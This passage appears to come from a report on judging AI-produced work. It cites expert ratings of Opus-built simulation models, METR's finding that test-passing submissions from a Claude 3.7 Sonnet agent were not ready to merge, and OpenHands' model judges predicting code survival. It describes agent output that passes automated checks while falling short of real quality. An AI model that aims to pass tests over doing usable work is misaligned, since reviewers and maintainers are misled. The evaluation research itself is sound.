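This careful execution check agreed well with people. Two experts rated 30 of the models without seeing the scores, and the rank correlation between their average rating and the evaluator's score was 0.94. But when experts looked at the layout of the 31 Opus models that had scored at least 70, they found eight severely disordered. The simulation results don't depend on where the blocks are or whether the lines between them cross, but both matter to an engineer who has to review or change the model.

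A model judge might notice a tangled diagram, though Zhang and colleagues used human experts for this. In their data, seven models that closely resembled the reference scored zero, while models with a clearly different structure did about as well as the similar ones once they had passed the first checks. A judge that rewards resemblance to a known design would therefore overrate some models that fail and underrate some that work.

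Software can also work without being usable. In August 2025, METR had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed all the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one still had a fault in its main function.

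METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each submission that had passed, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original developers had taken for an average task. At $60 an hour, that is $26, far more than a few verdicts from a judge would cost. These figures don't describe current agents, because the model is now old, there were only four submissions, and both projects have unusually strict standards. Even so, tests of what a program does can't show whether its documentation is clear.

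Some of these problems don't need a model judge. A formatting tool can find layout errors in code, and a coverage tool can measure how much of the new code the agent's tests run. Documentation and readability are harder to reduce to rules, so a model's opinion may be the only cheap check.

It is still uncertain how good a model judge's opinion is. OpenHands tried to predict whether people would keep an agent's code, using a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Judges trained only on benchmark-style data, where tests typically decide what counts as a success, scored 0.45 to 0.48. Training on records of which code had survived in real projects raised the score to 0.69. A judge at that level is useful for deciding what a person should review first, but too weak to replace the review.
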